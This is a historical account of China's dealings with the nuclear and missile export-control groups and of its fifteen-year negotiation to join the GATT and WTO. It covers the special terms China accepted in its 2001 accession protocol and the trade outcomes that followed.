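| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear goods, and civilian goods with nuclear uses | Member since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, disease agents and related equipment | Outside, but its chemical controls match |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Outside, but applies the guidelines |

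None of the export-control groups is based on a treaty or has inspectors or penalties. The members agree on a list of goods and on conditions for selling them, and each applies the rules through its own export licences. They also tell one another about sales they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply go to another supplier. Decisions require consensus, so any member can veto rules or new members.

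In the 1980s China was outside the export-control groups, so it could ignore their rules and take business that their members turned down. Its arms and nuclear companies found customers in Pakistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

### Missile rules without a vote

The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987. Its strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly what is needed to deliver a simple nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* points out that the founders regarded China as a target of the controls. China thus later agreed to follow rules that were partly meant to keep missile technology away from it.

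China was also becoming a missile exporter. It sold medium-range DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia, and in 1988 its leaders promised not to sell more of that kind. It was developing two shorter-range missiles for export, the M-9 and the M-11. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying M-11 technology to Pakistan. The sanctions stopped sales of fast computers and American satellites to China, whose rockets had begun to launch such satellites for paying customers.

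Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that Washington sent six senior officials to Beijing in 1991 alone to discuss missile sales. China promised verbally late that year, and in writing early in 1992, to observe the group's guidelines if the United States lifted its sanctions, which it did in March.

The two governments understood this promise slightly differently. China had agreed to the guidelines as they stood in 1987, but not to the annex, which lists the parts and materials that go into missiles. Chinese officials said they had their own list but would not show it to the Americans. A Chinese company could therefore sell gyroscopes or special steel to a foreign missile factory, and Beijing could still maintain that it was keeping its promise.

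Even the status of complete missiles was open to dispute. China advertised the M-11 as having a range of just under 300 kilometres with a warhead much heavier than 500 kilograms. With a lighter warhead, it would fly further and exceed the 300-kilometre limit. In August 1993 the United States concluded that China had again sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions that blocked some satellite exports.

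A joint statement in October 1994 closed this gap. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles that were "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, whatever warhead the seller described. The statement still did not cover parts. The United States lifted the 1993 sanctions a few weeks later.

In November 2000 China extended its commitments to missile parts, promising not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons and to publish export controls. In return the United States waived further sanctions and agreed to resume processing satellite licences. Less than a year later it sanctioned another Chinese company over missile parts for Pakistan, and those sanctions blocked the licences again. China published its regulations and control list anyway, in August 2002, two months before its president, Jiang Zemin, visited President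 George W. Bush in Texas.

The 2002 list largely adopted the annex that China had refused ten years earlier. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says China "borrowed" the group's guidelines and annex. By 2002, China had accepted most of a member's duties through a series of bargains with one member, the United States, without gaining a vote on the rules or a share of the information.

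Staying outside gave China one advantage, since new rules did not bind it automatically. In 1993 the members extended their guidelines to missiles of any size intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. China had accepted only the 1987 version, so Washington had to bargain separately for anything more.

### The application of 2004

China opened talks with the Missile Technology Control Regime in February 2004 and applied to join that July. The 34 members discussed the application in Seoul in October and did not admit China. *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, in Arms Control Today, cites an American official who said the group's silence about China after the meeting showed that the application had failed. SpaceNews reports that the members decided to continue discussing it at their next annual meeting, in Spain in September 2005. The members avoided the subject at that meeting.

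American and British officials interviewed for an account that China Digital Times reprinted attributed the delay to doubts about whether China was keeping its promises. Paula DeSutter, an American assistant secretary of state, later told a congressional commission that China's "irregular enforcement" of its own regulations gave Washington "deep reservations".

The members also had little to gain from admitting China, which had already promised to apply their rules and had published a list. Membership would have given China a veto over changes to those rules and access to confidential reports about suspicious sales, some of which involved Chinese companies. Keeping China out did the members little harm as long as it went on applying the guidelines, and the hope of joining might encourage it to enforce them better. The Arms Control Association lists eleven other applicants that the members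 also did not admit at a later meeting.

### Two nuclear groups that let China in

The Zangger Committee works out which nuclear exports need safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China had already accepted the basic duty to require safeguards on its nuclear exports when it joined the treaty in 1992, so joining the committee in October 1997 added little to its obligations.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has stricter rules than the Zangger Committee. Since 1992 its members have agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a state without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless that state accepts "full-scope safeguards", which cover all its nuclear plants, including those it built itself. Pakistan had a weapons programme and would not accept this condition. China was already building one power reactor for Pakistan and wanted to build more, which is probably the main reason China joined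 the Zangger Committee in 1997 but not the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

In 2004 China reversed its position and applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* dates the application to 26 January. The group's 40 members accepted it on 28 May. Three days earlier, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, China had announced fines on two companies for breaking its missile export rules. It was the first time Beijing had made such penalties public.

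The Arms Control Association says that China's application to the nuclear group had firmer support within the American government than its bid to join the missile group, partly because China was already an acknowledged nuclear power. The nuclear group also had more to gain from admitting China. Lucas emphasises in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the group would now include all five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Joining also required China to accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of future sales, whereas it had made most of its comparable concessions on missiles before applying to the missile group.

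### Reactors for Pakistan

On 5 May 2004, about three weeks before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China signed a contract to build Pakistan a second power reactor, at Chashma in Punjab province. The group's guidelines allowed this because a state that joins later has to require full-scope safeguards only for agreements it makes after adopting the rules.

Pakistan and China then agreed on a third and a fourth reactor at the same site, and the plans were public by 2010. The United States said these went beyond the projects China had told members about when it joined, and that China would need the group's permission. China did not ask for it, and its officials said that the sales were peaceful, that the IAEA would inspect the reactors, and that the sales were part of cooperation the two countries had agreed on before 2004.

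The dispute is over what counts as an earlier agreement. The guidelines mention "agreements" and not only contracts for particular reactors, which gives China's reading some support. But if a general promise to cooperate covers every reactor later built under it, the exemption would never end and the rule would never apply to Pakistan. The American reading fits the rule's purpose better, but it is hard to conclude more than that because the members have not published what China told them in 2004.

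American objections also had less force after September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at Washington's urging, exempted India from full-scope safeguards. Like Pakistan, India had nuclear weapons and was outside the NPT. The cases differed because India had asked the group for a decision and made promises in return, but many governments found it awkward to defend nuclear sales to India while condemning those to Pakistan.

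The group could not have stopped China anyway, because it has no penalties and decides by consensus, so China could block any criticism of itself. The two reactors began operating in 2016 and 2017, and China went on to build two larger ones near Karachi.

### What sanctions and inducements bought

American pressure worked best on nuclear sales to Iran. Before President Bill Clinton could put the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect, he had to certify that China was not spreading nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros describe the commitments the United States obtained first. After a Chinese company sold ring magnets, a part used in enriching uranium, to an uninspected plant in Pakistan, China promised in May 1996 not to assist such plants anywhere. It published nuclear export controls in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee the following month. It also promised in writing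 to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

The last promise went beyond the NPT, which allows peaceful nuclear trade with members under inspection, and Iran was one. China gave up selling Iran two power reactors and a plant for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas needed for enrichment. There is some evidence that China meant to keep the promise. In early 1998 the United States privately raised a sale of chemicals with nuclear uses to Iran, and Medeiros reports that Chinese officials investigated and cancelled it.

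It is less clear that access to American reactors persuaded Beijing. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that the leadership had acted mainly to improve relations with Washington, and that the nuclear industry had not pushed hard for the deal because it could already buy from Russia, France and Canada. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, describes the industry as keen to get American technology, at least when China was deciding whether to join the NPT, but she does not think this would have been enough by itself. If relations with Washington were the real inducement, the promise depended on them too. A foreign ministry official implied in late 1997 that China could resume nuclear exports to Iran.

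Sanctions and satellite licences probably helped to stop China from selling complete M-9 and M-11 missiles to Iran, a sale the two countries had discussed, but they did much less to stop transfers of parts and expertise. Chinese companies helped Iran to build a missile with a range of 180 kilometres, well below the group's limit, and some of the production equipment they supplied was reportedly used for Iran's much longer-range Shahab-3. In 2001 Medeiros was still reporting exports of missile technology to both Iran and Pakistan.

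Something similar had happened with anti-ship missiles, which the group's strictest controls did not cover. In 1987 the United States froze plans to relax limits on technology sales to China because China had sold Silkworm missiles to Iran. In March 1988 China promised to stop, but it then helped Iran develop its own version. It made another promise in 1997 about two newer types, and the CIA reported in 1998 that those shipments had apparently ended. By 1999 the press was reporting a new contract to improve Iran's missiles. China tended to interpret such promises narrowly and comply with their literal terms.

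The promises still had some value, because a complete missile is a more immediate threat than a crate of gyroscopes, and each agreement made the next loophole easier to identify. They were weak partly because Beijing had limited control over its own exporters. The government had told its arms industries to support themselves financially, and until the late 1990s it had few published rules it could use to stop their sales. Gallagher argues that China had more to lose from sanctions as its economy opened, so it became more careful and avoided controversial sales when the likely penalty exceeded the profit.

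Satellite licences were a clever inducement in one respect, because some of the Chinese companies that launched satellites also had a stake in missile exports. But by the late 1990s Congress was worried that satellite launches were helping China improve its own missiles, and it tightened the rules in 1998. After that, Washington could not easily grant the licences, whatever China did about missile exports to Pakistan.

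China also had leverage. After American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, it broke off most arms-control talks with the United States for over a year. According to Medeiros, it also implicitly linked further movement on missile exports to American plans to provide Taiwan with missile defences. To Beijing, it was odd that Washington treated Chinese missiles for Pakistan as proliferation but American weapons for Taiwan as ordinary trade.

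Beijing also objects more generally that a few rich suppliers decide what poorer states may buy. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2023) describes peaceful use of chemistry as an "inalienable right" of the chemical treaty's members, and China makes a related complaint about American controls on AI chips. The objection has some substance, because the supplier groups choose their own members and the countries affected by their decisions have no vote. But it is weaker coming from China, which copied the missile group's list, asked to join that group, and holds a veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

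In June 2016, China used its veto to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, insisting that new members must first belong to the NPT. A few days later India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, where China's own application had been pending for twelve years.

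## Fifteen years of talks on joining the world trade system, 1986–2001

China could apply the missile group's guidelines without joining, but only members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had a legal right to one another's best tariff treatment. China's bilateral trade treaties contained similar promises, but these were easier to withdraw.

In 1971, the year China won the UN seat, its trade and foreign ministries advised against joining the GATT and called it a tool of American imperialists. Gao (2023), in *China's Changing Perspective on the WTO*, dates the change of mind to 1982, when five government departments jointly recommended taking part. By then China was reforming its economy and did 80 per cent of its trade with GATT members.

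### The opening claims

When China approached the GATT in July 1986, it wanted to resume the seat that the Republic of China had given up in 1950, not apply for a new one. It also claimed the rights of a developing country. In return, it offered to cut tariffs rather than promise to import fixed amounts.

A returning founder could argue that it owed little more than its overdue subscriptions, which came to nearly 3 million Swiss francs by the mid-1980s. Members could demand special terms from a newcomer, and any of them could refuse to apply the treaty to it, but it was doubtful whether they could do either to a founder. Shen (1988), the vice-minister who led China's delegation, made its case in a statement, *Communication from China*, arguing that the revolution of 1949 had not changed China's identity in international law, so "the deposed regime in Taiwan" could not withdraw in its name.

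Members could reasonably answer that the UN recognised the ROC government when it withdrew. Beijing then did nothing to keep the seat for over thirty years, while several members cancelled tariff preferences they had given the ROC.

China was selective about which parts of its old membership it wanted back. The 1947 terms let founders keep certain laws that conflicted with GATT rules if those laws were in force on 30 October 1947. China asked for a new cut-off date, which would have protected laws it had passed since. GATT's *Examination of the Foreign Trade Regime* (1988) records that members asked how China could want both its original membership and a different date. The Chinese delegate replied that so much had changed since 1950 that it suited everyone not to apply the treaty retroactively.

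The two sides avoided a fight over the word "resumption". Raghavan (1986), in *Chinese Move to "Resume" Membership of GATT*, reported from Geneva that members expected China to negotiate terms whatever it called its request, and Shen accepted this in 1988. The word also suited Western governments, because a founder's return set no precedent for the Soviet Union, which they wanted to keep out. China therefore kept the language of resumption for nine years but lost most of the benefit of resuming membership rather than joining anew.

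China stood to gain from being treated as a developing country. Under GATT rules, developing countries were not expected to match the concessions they received, and SUNS (1988), a Geneva trade bulletin, reported that China claimed this exemption. Developing countries could also qualify for especially low tariffs in rich countries. The CIA thought American tariff preferences were perhaps Beijing's main reason for its interest in GATT, since membership was one of three legal conditions for getting them. China's low income per person supported its claim, but the United States answered that China was too large a trader to need such help.

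China offered to cut tariffs, but in a planned economy a tariff cut may have no effect, because officials decide what to import regardless of price. When Poland joined in 1967, members therefore made it promise to increase its imports from them by 7 per cent a year. China wanted to avoid a similar commitment. Shen said that detailed plans would cover only 20 per cent of imports in 1988 and that 60 per cent would be free of any plan.

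China got its way and could offer tariff cuts instead of committing to an import target, but members then needed to know that prices governed its trade. They asked about subsidies, import licences, state trading companies and price controls. These questions reached much further into the Chinese economy than an import target would have.

Shen also rejected special obligations for "non-market" economies, a safeguard that members could use only against Chinese goods, and a special review of China's trade policy. China accepted versions of all three in 2001.

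### How members set the price

The World Trade Organization (WTO) kept the GATT's entry rule almost unchanged as Article XII of its founding agreement. Neither version specified the terms on which a state could join, so members settled them in two sets of talks.

Any member could ask the applicant for a bilateral deal on tariffs and access to its market. About forty asked China, according to Bhala's *Enter the Dragon* (2000). The applicant's promises then went into a single schedule that applied to every member. If China had agreed on a tariff of 15 per cent on some product with Australia and 10 per cent with New Zealand, the 10 per cent rate would have applied to imports from both.

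Meanwhile, a working party of interested members examined the applicant's laws and wrote a protocol of common terms. The terms covered matters that were not specific to any product, such as subsidies, the publication of trade rules and the right to appeal to a court.

Members rarely held the two-thirds vote that Article XII requires. O'Quinn (1996), in the Heritage Foundation paper *How to Bring China and Taiwan into the World Trade Organization*, calls the bilateral talks a "choke point" because a member could hold up an applicant by not finishing its own talks. A small country that did this might have been pressed to give way, but nobody was going to admit China over American objections, so the deal with the United States mattered most.

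Washington worried that China would play members off against one another. The European Union and Japan were more willing than the United States to let China meet some requirements after it had joined, and New Zealand settled as early as 1997. These governments gave up little by being agreeable, because any concessions the Americans later won would apply to them too. They could stay on good terms with Beijing while Washington pressed for tougher terms.

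### Tiananmen and the missed deadline

The early talks were friendly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral Agreement on China's Entry into the WTO* says that China and the United States made progress in May 1989 and expected to finish by the end of the year. After the killings around Tiananmen Square that June, Western governments imposed sanctions and the talks stopped.

The ministry's account probably overstates what the two sides lost. In February 1992 the working party was still assessing how China's trade system worked (Lai 2001, *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA*). Until that year China's official aim was a "planned commodity economy". One of its delegates had told the GATT in 1988 that the phrase meant a "socialist market economy", but the Communist Party did not adopt that wording until October 1992. The same month, China agreed to remove many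 of its trade barriers over five years, and the United States promised to support its membership.

China then set itself a deadline of 1 January 1995, so that it could join the WTO as a founder. In June 1994 its negotiators reported that they had removed over 200 non-tariff barriers (SUNS, 1994). The working party's Swiss chairman, Pierre-Louis Girard, had drafted the elements of a protocol, but a month later China's chief negotiator, Long Yongtu, publicly listed some ten demands in it as unacceptable and "not negotiable" (Raghavan, *China Takes Tough Public Stand at GATT*, 1994). Chinese tariffs still averaged about 35 per cent, with those on cars at 80 to 100 per cent, and the deadline passed without a deal.

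Bhala calls the deadline clumsy. It put pressure on China, which stood to lose founder status by missing it. Beijing valued that status highly as a sign of rank, but the other members gained nothing from it.

Over the next two years China gave up most of its opening position. In November 1995 Charlene Barshefsky, then deputy US trade representative, gave China a 13-page "road map" of US requirements. In December China applied to accede under Article XII, like any newcomer. A year later it dropped its general claim to developing-country treatment and agreed to negotiate transition periods for particular industries. It also cut its average industrial tariff from 42.7 per cent in 1992 to 23 per cent by the end of 1996.

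Some Chinese officials lost patience. Wu Jiahuang, who ran the customs administration's tariff department, complained of "excessive demands" and called the application a "sunken boat". The United States did not soften its position.

### The offer of April 1999

Premier Zhu Rongji arrived in Washington in April 1999 with the largest concessions China had yet made. They covered tariffs, farm goods, banking, telecommunications and foreign companies' right to distribute their own products in China. Barshefsky, by now the US trade representative, wanted to accept, and so did the State Department and the National Security Council. President Bill Clinton's chief of staff, his economic adviser Gene Sperling and the Treasury wanted to hold out for more.

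Clinton refused the offer, mainly because he could not be sure of winning the votes in Congress that a deal would require. The House of Representatives had impeached him four months earlier, and Republicans were accusing his administration of taking illegal Chinese campaign money and of letting China steal nuclear secrets.

On 8 April, while Zhu was still in the country, Barshefsky's office published a 17-page list of what it claimed he had offered, without consulting the Chinese. American companies now knew what Clinton had turned down, and many lobbied him to secure those terms. Zhu's opponents in Beijing could also read the list, and he had not secured an agreement in return. The Chinese government denied having made some of the promises and withdrew others.

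In May 1999 China suspended the trade talks for four months over the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. The bombing killed three journalists, and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing in response. The United States called the bombing an accident and eventually agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the damage to the Chinese embassy.

### The argument in Beijing

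Bhala estimates that state-owned companies employed more than 150 million people and received about 85 per cent of bank loans while producing less than a third of China's output. Zhu was trying to reform them, but their ministries resisted. A coordinating committee on the GATT had been too weak to overrule the ministries, and the government abolished it in 1998. The trade ministry took over the committee's job but had no authority over the other ministries.

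Six ministries and the steel bureau asked who had decided on the April concessions and why nobody had consulted them. Lai, who relies partly on press reports, writes that Zhu offered the Politburo his resignation. President Jiang Zemin defended him, saying Zhu had stayed within the Politburo's limits, though he might have moved "a bit fast and early". After the bombing, some officials reportedly called Zhu a traitor.

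Reformers wanted to join the WTO partly because membership would help them against these opponents. A ministry could delay a domestic reform for years or reverse it once its sponsor had left office. If China had promised the same reform to the other WTO members, they would complain if it broke the promise and might impose trade penalties. The talks also changed the question ministries had to answer, from whether their own industry would benefit to whether it should keep China out of the WTO.

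Cao Jianming, a legal scholar, made the economic case for joining in a study for the government that autumn. Several ministries wanted China to wait until its car, electronics and telecommunications companies were stronger. Cao replied that protection was keeping them weak, citing television makers, which had lost most of their home market to foreign brands and then won it back within a few years. Jiang later told officials that WTO rules would help "govern the government".

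But the opponents' fears were reasonable. In February 2000 more than 20,000 miners and their families rioted in north-eastern China when the state closed a large mine as part of its preparations for membership. The state had offered the miners about $68 for each year they had worked.

The reformers eventually won by having fewer people make the decision. Jiang took over the party's finance and economics group from Zhu, who became his deputy, and the leadership told the press to avoid sensational coverage of the talks. Drawing on interviews with officials, Feng also concludes in *The Politics of China's Accession to the World Trade Organization* that the top leaders drove the process and partly bypassed a reluctant bureaucracy. Zhu reportedly told Jiang that if they missed this chance, the next attempt would cost much more.

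### The deal of 15 November 1999

Jiang and Clinton agreed to resume talks when they met in New Zealand in September. Barshefsky and Sperling flew to Beijing on 10 November for talks planned to last two days. The talks nearly collapsed twice, and the Americans were preparing to leave on the morning of the 15th when the trade ministry asked them to come back. Zhu met them that morning, and the two sides signed an agreement in the afternoon.

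Bhala gives enough detail to compare the result with April. The April column below relies on the American version of Zhu's offer, parts of which China disputed:

| Issue | On the table in April | Agreed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Average industrial tariff | 9.44% by 2005 | 9.4% by 2005 |
| Average farm tariff | 17% by 2004 | 17% by 2004 |
| Tariff on cars | 25% by 2005 | 25% by July 2006; foreign firms may offer car loans at once |
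| Foreign stakes in paging and internet-type services | Up to 51% | Up to 50%, after two years |
| Foreign stakes in other telecoms | Up to 49% within four years | Up to 49% after five years (mobile) or six (fixed-line) |
| Foreign banks' business in Chinese currency | With companies after two years, individuals after five | The same |
| American quotas on Chinese textiles | In dispute; the US wanted to keep them until 2010 | End in 2005, but the US may restrict surges until the end of 2008 |
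| Special safeguard against other Chinese goods | Length in dispute | 12 years |
| Non-market method in dumping cases | In dispute | 15 years |

Clinton gained almost no extra access to China's market by waiting, and he got slightly less on cars and telecommunications. He did gain more protection for American industries, which could use special measures against Chinese imports for over a decade. Those terms helped win votes in Congress, but it is hard to credit them to the delay because China might have agreed to them in April.

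*Bargaining with the Rising Power* (Xu 2015), a study of these negotiations, found that China resisted American pressure most on issues where a politically strong industry and ministry backed its position. The telecommunications result fits that finding. The information industry minister, Wu Jichuan, openly opposed foreign entry, and his ministry had been forcing foreign investors to unwind more than $1.4 billion of joint ventures. Foreign investors gained entry, but without the majority stakes that Washington had wanted.

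China also made the Americans drop a demand to end the state's control of fertiliser sales, which it said kept prices down for farmers.

### Congress, Europe and the last disputes

Congress had no vote on whether China joined the WTO, but it controlled American tariffs. Under the 1974 Jackson-Vanik amendment, it reviewed China's normal tariff treatment every year, which conflicted with WTO rules. Clinton therefore asked Congress to grant China "permanent normal trade relations".

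A no vote in Congress would not have kept China out of the WTO. The United States would have had to declare that WTO rules did not apply between the two countries, and China could then have withheld many of its new concessions from American companies while granting them to European and Japanese ones. Despite this, most House Democrats voted against the bill because labour unions feared the loss of factory jobs. To win over doubters, the bill's supporters added a commission to monitor human rights in China. The House passed the bill on 24 May 2000 by 237 to 197, and the Senate followed in September by 83 to 15.

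The European Union had signed its own agreement with China on 19 May, five days before the House vote. The American deal already contained most of what European exporters wanted, so the EU's negotiators concentrated on the rest. They obtained lower tariffs on about 150 products, including a cut from 65 to 10 per cent on spirits, and more licences for insurers. They failed to get China to allow majority foreign stakes in mobile telephone companies, but it agreed to allow 49 per cent stakes two years sooner than it had promised the Americans. All these terms also applied to American companies.

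The working party still had to finish the protocol, and the old argument about developing-country status came back in the talks on farm subsidies. WTO rules let developing countries spend up to 10 per cent of the value of their farm output on trade-distorting subsidies, and developed countries up to 5 per cent. China, with hundreds of millions of poor farmers, wanted the 10 per cent limit, while the United States and other farm exporters wanted 5. In June 2001 they settled on 8.5 per cent. The Chinese and American governments had kept the talks going even though a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane had collided off the Chinese coast in April.

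Mexico was the last member to settle, in September 2001. Its factories made many of the same goods as China's, and it held out until China agreed to let it keep its existing anti-dumping duties for six years. The working party finished four days later. Trade ministers meeting in Doha, Qatar, approved China's entry on 10 November, and China became a member on 11 December.

### Taiwan, one day later

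In January 1990, Taiwan applied to join the GATT as "the Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", the islands that its government controls. The entry rule allows any territory that runs its own trade policy to apply this way, and Hong Kong had become a member in 1986 while still a British colony. Beijing's condition was that Taiwan should not enter first. Members respected this when the GATT set up a working party on Taiwan in September 1992, with the understanding that they would examine the two applications separately but approve China's before Taiwan's.

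Taiwan was ready much sooner. It agreed to join as a developed economy, offered to cut its average industrial tariff from 5.2 to 3.8 per cent, and finished its deal with the United States in August 1998. But other governments were in no hurry to complete Taiwan's talks, because it could not join until China was ready. One American official told reporters in 1995 that nobody in the working party had "the stomach" to propose separating the two cases.

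The delay left Taiwan hoping that Beijing's talks would succeed. If a new round of world trade negotiations began first, members might decide that Taiwan's earlier concessions were no longer enough. Beijing expected membership to put pressure on Taiwan to lift its ban on direct trade with the mainland, since WTO members may not normally discriminate against one another.

The order of entry created another difficulty because China, once a member, could ask Taiwan for a bilateral deal of its own. Beijing probably would not want such talks because they would make Taiwan look like a separate state, and Taiwan probably would not want them because China could use them to block its entry. Bhala describes a solution under discussion in February 2000, in which China's membership would take effect only after thirty days and members would approve Taiwan in the meantime.

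WTO ministers in Doha approved Taiwan's accession on 11 November 2001, a day after they approved China's and a month before China could vote. Taiwan became a member on 1 January 2002, with the same formal rights as China.

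## What China accepted in the World Trade Organization, and what followed, 2001–2026

Sixteen governments joined the WTO between 1995 and January 2002. Fifteen of them signed a protocol, or treaty of entry, whose main text was no more than two pages of standard wording. China's was 11 pages, with nine annexes, and also made 143 paragraphs of the working party's report legally binding. Qin (2003) made this comparison in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* and concluded that China had entered under a special set of rules. With the tariff and services lists, China's accession documents came to about 800 pages, according to European Sources Online's *EU welcomes conclusion of work in Geneva* (2001).

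Members' tariffs have always differed, because each government negotiates its own. But the rules of conduct, such as those on subsidies or customs procedures, are supposed to be the same for everyone, and Qin counts this uniformity among the main achievements of the talks that created the WTO. Some clauses in China's protocol, known as WTO-plus terms, oblige China to do things that the general rules do not require. Others, known as WTO-minus terms, give China less protection than the general rules give others, mostly when a country wants to restrict Chinese goods.

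These are the main special terms in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), which contains the protocol:

| Section | Subject | Type | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Publication of trade rules, and appeals to courts | WTO-plus | No end date |
| 5 | Every company's right to import and export | WTO-plus | No end date; phased in over three years |
| 10 | Subsidies to state enterprises | WTO-minus | No end date |
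| 11 | Ban on most export taxes | WTO-plus | No end date |
| 15 | Non-market method in dumping cases | WTO-minus | One key clause ended in December 2016 |
| 16 | Special safeguard against Chinese goods | WTO-minus | December 2013 |
| 18 | Special reviews of China's compliance | WTO-plus | After ten years |

### Promises about how China would govern trade

Under section 2, China may enforce only those trade rules that it has published. It must give people a reasonable time to comment before a rule takes effect, and must normally answer questions about its rules within 30 days, whether from a government, a company or an individual. An incorporated paragraph also requires China to translate every trade rule into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of putting it into force, which no other member has to do. Because more than 20 national bodies and the provincial governments could make such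 rules, Qin thought China was almost certain to break the promise. By December 2002 American officials were reporting that the translations were late.

Section 2 also requires China to maintain tribunals that review officials' trade decisions, and to let anyone affected take the matter to a court. The general WTO rules make allowances for members whose legal systems do not fit this pattern, but China's protocol makes none. The tribunals must be independent of the agency whose decision they review. The protocol does not mention the Communist Party, so it leaves open how independent of the party they must be.

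Before joining, China let only about 35,000 Chinese companies import and export. Section 5 gave it three years to extend that right to every company in the country and to foreigners with no business there, except for a list of goods that the state would keep trading itself. China replaced its permits with simple registration in July 2004, five months early. By 2020, 531,000 companies were trading abroad, according to *Setting the Stage* (Gao, Raess and Zeng, 2023), which presents Chinese views of the country's membership.

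Other promises concerned the state's role in the economy. China agreed to let markets set prices, except for listed goods and services such as salt, tobacco, grain and postal services. It agreed that state-owned companies would buy and sell on purely commercial grounds, and that the government would not influence their commercial decisions "directly or indirectly". It also promised not to require foreign investors to hand over technology as a condition of approval. Qin calls this pledge "sweeping", since the WTO had no general agreement on investment and many developing countries did not want one.

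Section 11 obliges China to abolish export taxes, except on a list of named products. Most other members remain free to tax their exports.

Section 18 of China's accession protocol created a special review of its compliance. In 2001 the WTO reviewed the trade policies of its four largest traders every two years and those of other members less often. China faced a compliance review in each of its first eight years of membership and a final one by the tenth. Each time, sixteen WTO committees examined its conduct and reported to the General Council, the members' main decision-making body between ministerial meetings. The Council could then make recommendations.

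The United States had insisted on the reviews, but they achieved less than it had hoped. In 2002 China refused to answer questions from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada in writing, arguing that the protocol did not require it to. That first review ended without conclusions or recommendations. A recommendation would in practice have needed China's consent, because WTO members normally decide by consensus.

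### Terms that others could use against Chinese goods

WTO rules let a country act against another's domestic subsidy only if the subsidy is "specific", meaning it favours particular companies or industries. A tax break open to every business does not count. Section 10 of China's accession protocol makes this test easier to meet for Chinese subsidies. If state enterprises are the main recipients, or get a disproportionate share, other members can treat the subsidy as specific. Cheap loans open in theory to any company can therefore count as specific if state enterprises receive most of them.

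Part of Section 15 covers how to measure such subsidies. If conditions in China do not provide a suitable benchmark, an importing country may use a foreign one, such as the interest rate a commercial bank abroad would charge. This part has no end date.

The better-known part concerns dumping, which means selling a product abroad for less than it sells for at home. If a Chinese factory sells a pump for 65 dollars in China and 70 in Europe, it is not dumping, because Europeans pay more than Chinese buyers do. But under section 15, European officials could disregard the Chinese price and instead use the price of a similar pump in a market economy. If that price were 100 dollars, they would calculate a dumping margin of 30 dollars, or 43 per cent of the export price. A 43 per cent duty would then raise the pump's price in Europe to about 100 dollars.

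The case for this method is that 65 dollars may not be a market price. The factory may have bought cheap steel from a state company, or borrowed from a state bank that does not expect repayment. But the 100 dollars may be misleading too, because the comparison country may have higher wages or less efficient factories. If officials choose a country where the pump costs 80 dollars, the margin falls to 10 dollars, or 14 per cent. The exporter cannot control which country they choose or the prices there. To avoid the method, Chinese producers had to "clearly show" that market conditions prevailed in their industry.

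Section 16 let members restrict Chinese goods even when nobody had dumped or subsidised them. Ordinary WTO rules allow temporary limits on a sudden surge of imports, but the surge must threaten "serious injury" to local producers, and the limits normally apply to every exporting country. Under section 16 a member could single out China and had to show only "material injury", a lower standard. If one member's limits diverted Chinese goods to others, they could impose limits too. China could retaliate only if the restriction lasted more than two years, or more than three if its exports had grown in absolute terms and not just relative to local production.

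Members did not want China's terms to set a precedent that might bind them. The working party's report records that China's commitments were "solely those of China" and would not affect future negotiations or anyone else's rights.

### Tariffs and services

China also opened its market, as every new member has to. It agreed to cut its average maximum tariffs to 15 per cent on farm goods and 8.9 per cent on industrial goods by 2010, according to China Economic Review's *Specific WTO commitments on goods and services*. The cuts were larger on industrial goods that were a priority for the United States, from an average of 25 per cent in 1997 to 7 per cent, according to the US trade representative's *Background Information on China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*. China was to eliminate tariffs on computers and semiconductors by January 2005.

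China promised to open 100 service sub-sectors by 2007, close to the average of 108 in which developed countries had made commitments and well above the developing-country average of 54. Before 2001, foreign companies generally could not run wholesale or retail businesses in China, and China agreed to lift most of those restrictions within three years. By 2019, banks from 55 countries and regions had offices in China.

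China carried out the tariff cuts on time. Its average applied tariff fell from 15.3 per cent in 2001 to 9.9 per cent in 2005, as Gao and colleagues show from WTO figures. The average stayed close to that level until 2018, and by 2020 China had cut the tariff to 7.5 per cent, further than it had promised.

### What China gained

Membership gave China a legal right to most-favoured-nation treatment, apart from exceptions such as free-trade areas and section 16. China already received this treatment in most of its large markets, but the United States had granted it only one year at a time. When China joined, the permanent treatment that Congress had approved in 2000 took effect and the annual reviews ended.

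In practice, China therefore gained mostly certainty about American tariffs. A company deciding whether to build a factory in Guangdong to supply American shops no longer had to worry that Congress would raise tariffs the following summer. China also gained the right to have rich countries end their textile quotas, subject to the limits on import surges that it had accepted until 2008.

China's exports grew from $266 billion in 2001 to $2,591 billion in 2020. Mavroidis and Sapir (2019), in *China and the World Trade Organisation*, call membership a decisive factor in this success and note that China was the world's largest exporter by 2009. The effect of membership is hard to separate from that of domestic reforms, because Chinese leaders sought membership partly to protect those reforms from opponents at home.

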